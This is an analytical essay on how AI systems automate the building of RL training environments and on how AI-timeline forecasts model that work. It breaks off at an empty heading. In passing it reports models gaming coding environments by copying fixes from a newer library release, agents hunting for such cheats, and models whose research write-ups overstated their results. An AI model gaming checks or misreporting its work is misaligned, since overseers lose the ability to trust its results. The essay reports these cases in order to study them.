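Suppose a developer wants a model to learn to process expense claims. Someone has to choose that skill, build the software and files, write the tasks, write a verifier, confirm that each task has a solution, and remove ways to cheat.

People still choose most of what to teach. Xiaomi collects programming requests from its own employees, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for the semiconductor industry that starts from real work scenarios reviewed by experts. AI can help set the difficulty. In *GenEnv* (2025), a model invents tasks based on the agent's recent performance. But an agent's performance doesn't show which jobs customers want done.

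AI builds most of the setting. In Xiaomi's system for office tasks, one agent plans the folders, tools and database records, and others create them in parallel. A reviewing agent then checks that names, dates and totals match across the files. Other agents write local imitations of commercial software, including its error messages.

Models can also write tasks, but not reliably in one go. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that a model writing a task this way has trouble making it truly difficult, and that someone has to work out the right answer afterwards. *AutoGym* instead starts with a blueprint that specifies the valid solutions and the checks before building the environment.

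The verifier is harder to build. For an expense claim, a short program can check the total in the database, but a person or a model has to judge whether a note to the employee explains the decision properly. Xiaomi's agents write both kinds of check. Another agent studies attempts by weaker and stronger models, then rewrites criteria that reject good work or accept incomplete work. This removes many inconsistencies. However, agreement among AI models doesn't show that an accountant would agree with them.

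Confirming that a task has a solution is easier to automate. *UI-Mate* (2026), which covers tasks on a computer screen, requires every verifier $R$ to meet two conditions:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

The verifier must reject the starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$ and accept a correctly finished state $\mathcal{E}^*$. This test catches verifiers that always pass or always fail, but not one that accepts only the builder's own solution, so a second stage stress-tests and repairs the verifiers. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar review, which also checks that the model can find all the information it needs.

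AI has become useful for finding shortcuts in environments. Xiaomi noticed models installing a newer release of the library they were supposed to repair and copying the fix from it. It then had a dedicated agent look for ways to cheat in its coding environments. The agent found many leaks that the developers had missed, and it found more after each round of repairs. Xiaomi continued until the agent could no longer cheat in any of the environments. A model in training may still find a shortcut that the agent missed, so Xiaomi audits attempts throughout the run.

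### Tasks from existing code

Software is the easiest place to automate the whole process, because people have already written the programs and often the tests. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) plants bugs in working code instead of searching for old ones. An agent installs a Python project and runs its tests. The system then creates possible bugs, for example by asking a model to rewrite a function, or by automatically deleting a condition or changing an operator. It keeps a bug only if it makes at least one passing test fail. Finally, a model writes a bug report.

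About half of the candidates survived, leaving 50,137 tasks from 128 projects. They cost $1,360 in total, or about 3 cents per task, but this covered only some of the bug reports. At the stated price of 2.5 cents per report, a report for every bug would bring the cost to about 5 cents per task. One person also spent about 20 hours on the project, or less than two seconds per task, mostly extracting installation instructions from the agents' transcripts.

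The tasks are cheap partly because they are small. The median planted bug changes five lines. All tasks from a project also share one environment, so nobody has to get old versions of the software running again.

Mining real changes gives more natural tasks but a much lower yield. Liang and colleagues kept 2.2% of the changes they tested. They saved effort by reusing one set of installed packages for all changes made to a project in the same quarter, and processed the whole collection in 30 hours. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) divides the work among agents that build the environment, write the tests and write the problem statement. In Chen and colleagues' system, the building agent repeatedly checks its own work and looks for hacking while it works.

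*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from working programs, without needing old bug reports or existing tests. Its agents choose a feature of a program, remove the code behind it and describe what the feature should do. They run the original program on many inputs and turn the results into tests. Another agent removes any test that requires something the description doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message. The system then runs the tests six times in fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two runs without the feature and pass in the four runs with the original code.

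The remaining checks use AI agents' attempts at the task. One agent looks for leaked solutions. Another reviews four honest attempts to see whether the tests scored them correctly. Finally, a leading model tries each task several times, and the task stays only if some attempts pass and some fail. This process produced 5,545 tasks in 23 programming languages, with a median solution of 142 lines. Training on them raised the pass rate of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 from 10.0% to 21.7% on a separate test of software repair.

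### Generated worlds of tools

For work outside programming, developers can have models create the software as well as the tasks. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with more than 30,000 descriptions of software functions, such as searching for a flight or changing a booking. They linked functions with similar inputs and grouped them into more than 1,000 domains. For each domain, a model designed a database and wrote code that let each function read or change it. To make a task, the system followed the links to get a sensible sequence of functions, ran them, and wrote a user request that the sequence would satisfy. The database's final state served as the answer key.

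Fang and colleagues trained models to imitate successful attempts in these worlds, without RL. A 30-billion-parameter model rose from 26.3% to 55.3% on a test of telecom customer service, but only from 58% to 60% on airline tasks. For tasks that read the database without changing it, their filter keeps an attempt only if it uses exactly the planned functions and inputs. In imitation training this merely discards some good examples, but as an RL reward the filter would penalize a model for solving the task in another valid way.

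*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a pipeline in which an agent builds tasks for RL. One task is to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and with a food budget that depends on the price of the hotel. The agent first collects data about cities and hotels and writes functions for looking them up. It then writes an easy task, a program that solves it and another that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent repairs one of the programs. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder and updates both programs, adding new functions if necessary.

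DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, an experimental version of the model that had built them succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%. A model can therefore build tasks that it usually can't solve, because checking one trip is easier than searching through thousands of possible ones. RL on these tasks alone also improved results on three separate tests of tool use, with software the model hadn't practiced on, while RL on only code and search did not.

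Other teams have produced such environments in bulk. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 that run on code and databases. *SynthTools* (2025) describes 6,800 in which a language model simulates the software, with 79,925 tasks. Unlike code, a model can give conflicting responses, so SynthTools has to filter out tools that the model can't simulate consistently.

### Models that set their own tasks

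In self-play, one model both writes the tasks and attempts them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) applies this to programming. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the correct output. The model can then practice predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that matches several example inputs and outputs. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the model earns separate rewards for setting good tasks and for solving them.

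A simple rule for the first reward, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, is

$$r_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } p > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \end{cases}$$

The task-setter gets no reward for an impossible task, little for an easy one, and the most for a task that the solver only just manages. The tasks therefore get harder as the solver improves. POET's obstacle courses did the same, but a person had to program the obstacles.

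Rewarding a task-setter for tasks with low pass rates is only safe if the verifier is sound, because a verifier that wrongly rejects most good solutions also produces a low pass rate. This error is rare when a computer checks an answer by running a short program, but it may be common when a model grades a business plan. A model that practices only on its own programs also won't learn how a hospital schedules its nurses.

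DeepSeek has extended the idea to whole environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training a model to build better tasks by rewarding their difficulty and correctness. The reward for correctness guards against tasks that are hard only because they are broken. The paper calls the model's ability to build its own tasks "far from perfect". In the pipeline for coding tasks, separate agents design, build, attempt, inspect and repair each task. DeepSeek rechecks tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run, because new attempts can reveal faults that earlier checks missed.

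### Faster copies of slow simulators

An environment can also be scarce because it runs too slowly. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used coding agents to rewrite five games and physics simulators to run faster. The rewrites cost between 5 cents and about $6 each in AI fees. The $6 figure, for a Pokémon battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code, is an extrapolation from five of its roughly 30 parts. Training in the new version of that simulator ran about 22,000 times as fast as in the old, mainly because a graphics chip could run thousands of battles at once.

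Each rewrite goes through four levels of checks. The agent first tests each part separately, then the parts together, and then whole games with identical actions in the old and new versions. Finally, Karten and colleagues train a player in one version and test it in the other. The early checks matter most. An agent working on a simulated running robot failed to find the physics errors in 42 rounds when it had only whole-run comparisons, but succeeded in five rounds with all the checks.

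The low cost leaves out the time people spent writing prompts and designing tests. The method also suits simulators that behave predictably, and four of the five projects had an existing program to copy. For the fifth, a card game, Karten and colleagues first built a slow version from rules on the web. The checks caught an early attempt that used the rules of a different card game. Copies of office software may benefit less from such speedups, because a large language model usually takes far longer to choose an action than the software takes to respond.

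### Survival rates and comparisons with human work

All these methods borrow their answers from something more reliable than the model's opinion:

| Method | Where the right answer comes from | Candidates kept | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting bugs in working code | Existing tests | 50% | 3 cents per task and 20 hours of work in total |
| Mining past changes | Existing tests, run before and after the change | 2.2% | 30 hours of processing in total |
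| Generating new games and puzzles | Rules written by a model | 60%, or 80% if people review the themes | About $4 per environment |
| Rewriting simulators | The original simulator | All five attempted | 5 cents to about $6 each |

The third row comes from *AutoEnv* (2025), in which coding agents turn a theme into rules and a working environment. The percentages aren't comparable as measures of skill, because each method has a different criterion for success. A planted bug only has to break a test, while a mined change must improve the test results without breaking anything.

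Yang and colleagues made the closest published comparison with human material. For each kind of bug, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 507 successful repairs, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Training on real bugs that a model had put back into the code gave a score of 9.2%, bugs that arose when a model rewrote a function gave 8.8%, and automatic edits gave 8.6%, differences within the margin of error. Bugs that a model had planted deliberately gave only 5.7%. Bug reports written by a model were about as useful as the original ones. The experiment shows that AI can replace human bugs and descriptions, but it didn't test whether AI can replace human verifiers, because people had written the tests in every case.

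To test how much the checks matter, Ye and colleagues used the same training setup on filtered collections of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 tasks and on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped most of the checks. The 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than the 8,000 on all three tests, and even the 1,000 filtered tasks gave slightly better results on two of them. The filters also selected tasks of suitable difficulty, so some of the advantage may have come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from sounder verifiers.

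Scores also rose with the number of filtered tasks, but this result is less certain. If each training step used 32 tasks, as the settings suggest, the 70 steps would have covered at most 2,240 tasks. A model training on the pool of 3,000 would then have seen as many different tasks as one training on the pool of 5,545, and the difference in their scores could be chance.

### Where experts still work

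Companies that sell environments use a great deal of AI and a growing number of experts. Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include payments to the contractors who write most of the tasks. In May, Mercor was paying contractors at a rate of about $730 million a year. If salaries were, hypothetically, $50 million a year, its AI spending would be $150 million, about a fifth of what it paid contractors.

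In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody described how people and AI divide the work. For a legal environment, lawyers outline a case based on a real project, and models help fill it with emails, contracts and messages. The lawyers also write the questions and rubrics, and an AI assistant helps them see where an attempt went wrong. Mercor then scores ten attempts at a task, and AI systems and people check the scores. In the second quarter of 2026, experts worked 2.5 million hours for Mercor, the equivalent of almost 5,000 full-time workers.

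Foody argues that people have to write the tasks because a model can't reliably identify its own mistakes. A model might get half the criteria in a rubric wrong, which would make the rubric useless for training. He makes exceptions for math, some code, and cybersecurity, where one agent can attack a system that another defends. He also accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one, which helps companies that are behind but not the one with the best model.

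Mercor profits from the demand for experts, but the methods that work without experts support much of what Foody says, because they cover code, puzzles, simulators and tasks with exact conditions, all of which allow some independent check. DeepSeek's trip planner is a counterexample to any broader claim that a model can't test abilities beyond its own. Xiaomi's automatically written rubrics for office work challenge Foody's view more directly, but Xiaomi still pays outside suppliers for coding tasks.

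The growth in expert hours is consistent with AI contributing a lot. If AI made each expert five times as productive and labs wanted ten times as many tasks, expert hours would still double. The work that AI can't do limits how much productivity can rise. If people still have to do a share $h$ of the original work, each person can produce at most $1/h$ times as many tasks. If a fifth of the work is left, the limit is five times as many, even if AI does the rest instantly.

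### How strong the feedback loop is

Better models can build better environments, which can then train better models. Suppose an improvement of size $x$ leads, through better environments, to a further improvement of $rx$ in the next model, and so on. If $r$ is less than 1, the total improvement is

$$x(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{x}{1-r}$$

The loop brings the total gain to 1.25 times the original at $r = 0.2$ and five times the original at $r = 0.8$. If $r$ reaches 1, each round adds at least as much as the one before, and progress continues without any other source of improvement.

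There is some evidence for both halves of the loop. In Karten and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the running robot's simulator in 6 rounds, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash took 20. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes "essentially all" of the gains in post-training to larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of tasks and environments. That is the strongest statement from any developer about the value of automated building. However, DeepSeek deliberately used standard training algorithms, so it could hardly have credited the gains to them. It also reports that results kept improving with more RL compute, so it is hard to determine how much the environments alone contributed.

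Several things keep $r$ down. *PhantomEnvironments* notes that data written by a language model is subject to that model's limits, and proposes generating environments from fixed rules instead. An agent that inspects an environment may miss the same faults as the agent that built it. The checks also use a lot of computing power. At the $7.50 per attempt that Mechanize assumes for long tasks, DeepSeek's screen of 100 attempts would cost $750 per candidate, more than the $480 Mechanize estimates for one training run on the finished task. Shorter attempts cost much less, but automated building still replaces some labor costs with computing costs, so a lab that uses it to get enough environments could run short of chips.

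### Greenblatt's threshold

In his September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated when AI could build good environments mostly by itself, with people only making suggestions. He guessed, adding three question marks, that engineers need a few days to build a high-quality new class of environment. A model would therefore need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years. He expected partial automation to bring substantial gains before then, and saw no reason for a sudden jump when models reached that level. One reader replied that these earlier gains could let AI improve AI, and deserved more weight in his forecast.

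If the time horizon doubles every six or seven months, models on course to reach an 80% horizon of 24 hours by September 2028, three years after September 2025, would have an 80% horizon of about two to three hours in December 2026. METR's best-known figures use a 50% success rate, and models reach 80% only on much shorter tasks, so a 24-hour horizon at 50% would not meet Greenblatt's condition.

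However, Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that the horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was around 20 times METR's figure. If that ratio also holds at 80% success, a horizon of two to three hours becomes 40 to 60 hours, well past the threshold. Such tasks include installing an old project or copying a program's behavior, but not deciding what a good legal memo must contain. This rough calculation fits how developers now divide the work, with agents building the software and experts writing many of the rubrics.

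Epoch AI's October 2026 test of whether models can invent a new training method is only indirect evidence of whether they can build environments, because inventing a method requires a new research idea, while most environments need careful engineering and checking. The better of two models that hadn't seen a recent human method achieved 15% of that method's gain. More relevant here, the models' write-ups overstated their results, which would be a serious fault in an agent that certifies its own tasks.

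The threshold may also rise as models improve. Greenblatt suspected that the required horizon depends partly on how difficult the environment is. Foody says labs mostly don't yet train agents on work that takes more than ten hours, and expects them to move to tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. An agent that is reliable for a day could build the software for a 1,000-hour project, but it couldn't complete the project to confirm that it's feasible. It would need an existing solution to copy, such as a finished program, and many long projects in business or research don't have one.

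## How forecasting models treat environment building

Forecasting when AI will take over AI research requires an assumption about how fast labs can build new training environments. Most forecasters make this assumption implicitly, using models that include computing power and researchers' labor but have no variable for tasks or verifiers. The omission matters a great deal if AI speeds up environment building less than it speeds up the rest of the work.

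### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes environment building in its story but not in its equations. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that develops superhuman AI during 2027. OpenBrain generates and filters huge amounts of synthetic data, and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves working on long tasks. It also trains its models on a growing collection of games, coding challenges and research problems. Environment building is a large expense, but it stops being an obstacle once AI can do all the coding, because OpenBrain can then quickly produce environments for the skills its models still lack, such as research judgment. In reality, experts still write many of today's rubrics.

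The dates came from separate numerical models, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares with their replacement. One extrapolated METR's time horizon to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of a lab's programmers much faster and in many copies. With median settings, it gave January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. Its only input to software progress was labor.

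Another model covered the steps from there to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortened that time by a multiplier for AI's help. The multiplier speeds up any environment building included in the human estimate by the same factor as the rest of the work.

The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

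### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, replaced these models in December 2025. The new model predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. One is an Automated Coder, which can do all of a lab's coding. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A lab with a Superhuman AI Researcher no longer needs human researchers.

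A reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of the announcement, lists the equations. The core of the model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\,T\,X, \qquad E = C\,S$$

$S$ is software efficiency, the capability the lab gets from each unit of computing power. $T$ is research taste, and $X$ is the rate at which the lab completes experiments, which depends on coding labor and computing power. $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as $S$ rises. $C$ is training compute. Effective compute, $E$, determines how much of the coding AI can automate and how good its research taste is. Better AI therefore raises $T$ and $X$, which raise $S$.

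The model has no separate variable for data, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledges that it implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. The model therefore has training data improve three times as fast when AI triples the pace of algorithmic research, without accounting for the labor of producing that data. Greenblatt's argument about the trend partly supports this assumption for the past, but the trend gives little evidence about whether environment building would keep up with research that AI had accelerated several times over.

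With Lifland's settings, the model's median for an Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 by judgment, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks, which the model leaves out. Lifland gives no separate figure for data, but guesses that modeling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where labs can't fully rely on synthetic data. Data therefore presumably accounts for well under the full year and a half of delay.

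Kokotajlo finds it plausible that much larger versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research after training on environments that are orders of magnitude more diverse, many with far longer tasks. The ability to build new environments quickly and train on them might also make up for models' inability to learn continually on the job. Environment building would then be a way to overcome other obstacles rather than an obstacle itself, but only if it is quick.

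One commenter on the forum copy raised a different problem with extrapolating the trend. Labs have replaced much ordinary web text with material that experts create, such as mathematical proofs with every step written out, and the commenter argued that they can make this improvement only once. If so, some of the recent pace is temporary. One of the forecasters replied that their uncertainty about the current pace already covers that possibility.

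### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and combines coding and research taste into a single kind of labor:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is human labor, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets $1/(1-f)$ times as much human labor as before, or twice as much when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as much when it does 99%. Kwa guessed that $f$ was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. This share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and approaches 100% without reaching it.

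In the model, labor doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. With these inputs, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is around 2032. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

If environment building is among the tasks that people still do, the model assumes that every researcher whose other work AI has taken over can move to it. But the model cannot represent work that AI never automates. If environment building made up 20% of the tasks and AI could never do it, $f$ would stop at 80% and never reach the 99% milestone.

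### When a fifth of the work stays slow

These models give no figure for the share of research labor that goes into environments, so the following calculation uses invented numbers and comes from none of them. Suppose environment building is a share $h$ of the work, AI makes it $a$ times faster, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h/a + (1-h)/s}$$

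With $h = 20\%$, $a = 1$ and $s = 10$, the factor is $1/(0.2 + 0.08)$, or about 3.6. If AI also makes environment building ten times faster, the factor is 10.

| Speed-up of environment building | Whole, if the rest goes 10 times faster | Whole, if the rest goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 5 times | 8.3 | 21 |
| 10 times | 10 | 36 |

The top row barely improves when the rest of the work goes 100 times faster instead of 10, because $1/h$ caps the total speedup at 5. Doubling the speed of environment building helps more. Partly automating environment building is therefore worth a lot, and most automated systems for it now provide that.

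The factor of 3.6 also assumes that staff move into environment building, which would take up about 71% of the remaining labor (0.2 out of 0.28). A lab with a fifth of its staff on that work would need to move about another half of its staff to it. If those people couldn't build environments, and every advance needed the same amount of environment building, research would not speed up at all. The lab could instead hire more builders. Keeping up with research that goes ten times faster would take ten times as many, which at constant prices would raise a $1 billion annual budget to $10 billion. That is less than half of Anthropic's estimated yearly spending on computing, but there may not be enough suitable experts.

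Labor is only one input to research, so changes in its productivity have a smaller effect on dates. In Kwa's ranges, the exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.2, making labor 3.6 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 1.3, and making it 10 times as productive speeds it up by 1.6. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a rough labor share of 0.5, which gives factors of 1.9 and 3.2. On either assumption, the gap between slow and fast environment building is much narrower than the gap between 3.6 and 10. That gap would widen again if experiments were of little use without new environments, because extra computing power could then no longer make up for the missing labor.

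### Revised dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026, but never because of new evidence about data. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

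| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Four months of evidence about coding agents moved Lifland's median by at least as much as the allowance for mistakes and data had. In August, Lifland still listed data bottlenecks among the things the forecasting model leaves out, in almost the same words as before. AI Futures Project added a delay for the time it takes to train an AI model with improved software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely, but it did not add one for preparing the training material.

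For the new method based on programmers' speed, Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The speed-up includes writing an environment's code but not a lawyer's work on a rubric. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive by then even if environments for less checkable skills, including research taste, were still slow to build. In the model, that slowness would affect the interval between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher.

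The largest revision came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's help alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly all cognitive work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

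They reached these dates by extrapolating research taste, reported productivity and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and by keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate. A shortage of environments would affect such forecasts only if it had already slowed these trends. Extrapolation is still a reasonable basis for a forecast of a few months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which also have the cheapest and most reliable verifiers. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other labs are included.

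In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also doubts the productivity figures behind the new dates. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. If the lower figure is closer, AI has taken over much less of the research than the November forecasts imply, and more of the work that could be slow remains.

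Others revised their views in the same direction as the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who was very doubtful in December 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Forethought's three phases

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Forethought's 2026 article on data bottlenecks is the most detailed treatment of whether a shortage of training data, including environments, could stop the acceleration from compounding.

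Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A lab may need more data like what it has, data showing the same skills at a higher level, or data for skills its collection doesn't cover. The article then divides future progress into three phases. In the scaling phase, labs continue roughly as they do now until AI matches human researchers. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves AI faster and faster without much more hardware. In the last phase, AI learns the thousands of other jobs in the economy.

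Forethought concedes that data could significantly delay the scaling phase. Labs have plenty of code to train on but few examples of good research judgment, and skills that models learn through RL still seem to transfer poorly. If that continues, labs may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research, which is complex and varied. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model estimate dates for this phase, so Forethought's optimism about the later phases does not support their treatment of data.

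Forethought expects fewer problems during the explosion itself. AI then has to learn the lab's own research work, so the lab can see where its models fail and build demonstrations, tests and environments to address those failures. The lab also doesn't need ever more data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less computing power and data, and researchers can reuse a dataset in many experiments. Forethought worries more that some algorithms only help at a larger scale, which could stop the acceleration, but it counts that as a shortage of computing power.

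Forethought itself qualifies the claim about software progress. If much of the measured progress comes from better data, as Millidge also argues, someone has to keep improving the data during the intelligence explosion.

### Beyond human data

Forethought calls the best training material that people can readily provide the "human-quality ceiling". Examples include experts' step-by-step demonstrations and environments in which a model has to rebuild software that people wrote. Today's improvements mostly bring training data closer to this ceiling. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

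Above the ceiling, there is nothing left to collect, so AI would have to spend a lot of computing power thinking to produce better demonstrations than any it had seen, and to build environments that teach it to write better software than any that exists. Forethought considers this harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. People already build environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves. Data in some fields has also been approaching the ceiling for a while, and if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

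The other problem arises when AI invents new techniques. Forethought starts the explosion when a lab would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would then be faster, more knowledgeable and more numerous than the researchers, but would probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, but no such literature exists for a technique that AI invented last week. Environments built by people also go out of date, because they teach the research methods in use when they were built.

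AI could therefore match people at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using its own inventions, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Adding AI's own write-up to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, because a model with poor sample efficiency (the ability to learn from few examples) can't master an idea from a handful of papers. The lab would have to generate many varied examples or find better ways for models to learn. Either would take time, but Forethought would be surprised if these data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

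### Is every stage slowed equally?

Forethought mainly argues that data problems could slow an intelligence explosion without stopping progress from accelerating. Suppose it would take four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each stage 50% longer, the stages take six months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

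This works because the same percentage slowdown applies to both stages. More generally, suppose each stage would take $b$ times as long as the previous one without data constraints, and the slowdown from data grows by a factor of $g$ from one stage to the next. Each stage then takes $bg$ times as long as the previous one, and progress accelerates only if $bg < 1$. Forethought's equal slowdown means $g = 1$.

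| Where $b$ comes from | $b$ | Largest growth in the slowdown that still allows acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's example | 0.25 | Just under 4-fold per stage |
| Takeoff model behind *AI 2027* | 0.7 | About 1.4-fold per stage |
| AI Futures Model, median case, research taste only | 1.2 | None, since progress doesn't accelerate to begin with |

The stages differ in size between rows, so the figures are only a rough guide. The AI Futures Model's value is also uncertain, since successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. Still, the figures show that Forethought's conclusion holds if the underlying acceleration is as strong as in its example. With weaker acceleration, it holds only if the slowdown stays nearly constant.

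Forethought gives a reason to expect the same slowdown at every stage, because once AI is above the human ceiling, no later stage can draw on human data. But the slowdown depends on how hard that data is to replace, which could change from stage to stage. If more capable models need longer tasks, each attempt and each check uses more computing power, while the total available hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion. Forethought also notes that human experts can help with demonstrations and rubrics until fairly late, so early stages would have help that later ones lacked. The first technique that AI invents will probably resemble ones that people have written about, but later ones may not.

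Other changes would shrink the slowdown. AI that is better at research should also be better at building environments. Forethought argues in the body of its article that the paradigm tax disappears once models can learn a new technique from little data, but in the summary it describes a tax of about the same size on every new paradigm. It also suggests in a footnote that labs may already face a growing slowdown as they approach the human ceiling, in which case passing that ceiling would remove a drag on progress. Nobody has measured how the cost of building a sound environment changes as the model being trained on it improves, so an equal slowdown is a plausible middle assumption, but Forethought hasn't established it.

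### Research judgment at a moving frontier

A commenter on Forethought's article questioned whether the explosion could begin before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Researchers acquire good judgment from experience, which goes out of date as the field advances. An AI that needs thousands of examples to develop judgment about a technique may still be learning when the technique becomes obsolete. A commenter on the AI Futures Model similarly described research taste as a stock that loses value as the frontier moves. Reading every textbook and expert interview would raise the stock once but not maintain it.

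A toy version of this idea, again with no measured values, makes the difficulty clearer. Let $T$ be research taste and $x$ the number of experiments a month. Each experiment adds $e$ to taste. The frontier moves at a rate $kTx$, since good judgment and more experiments both speed up progress, and taste loses a share $\delta$ of its value for each unit the frontier moves. Taste stops growing when the gain $ex$ equals the loss $\delta k T^2 x$, which happens at

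$$T = \sqrt{\frac{e}{\delta k}}$$

Running more experiments does not improve the AI's research taste in the long run, because the AI learns faster but what it has learned also becomes obsolete faster. To double its long-run taste, the AI has to learn four times as much from each experiment, or acquire judgment that goes out of date a quarter as quickly. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, taste rises with effective compute, no matter how far research has moved from what people have documented.

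Forethought partly answers this objection by suggesting that human researchers could at first keep doing the parts for which there is little data, while AI makes up for poor judgment with constant checking and very long deliberation. Thousands of AI copies could also practice a new technique at once and share what they learned, which no human team can do. But if they practice through RL, someone has to build the environments, so the strength of the objection still depends partly on how quickly AI can build them for a technique it doesn't yet understand well.

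Some early evidence suggests that models can acquire research judgment without learning as efficiently as people. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, and it doesn't show how the model would do with techniques that nobody has written about, where both commenters expect problems.

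### From AI research to other jobs

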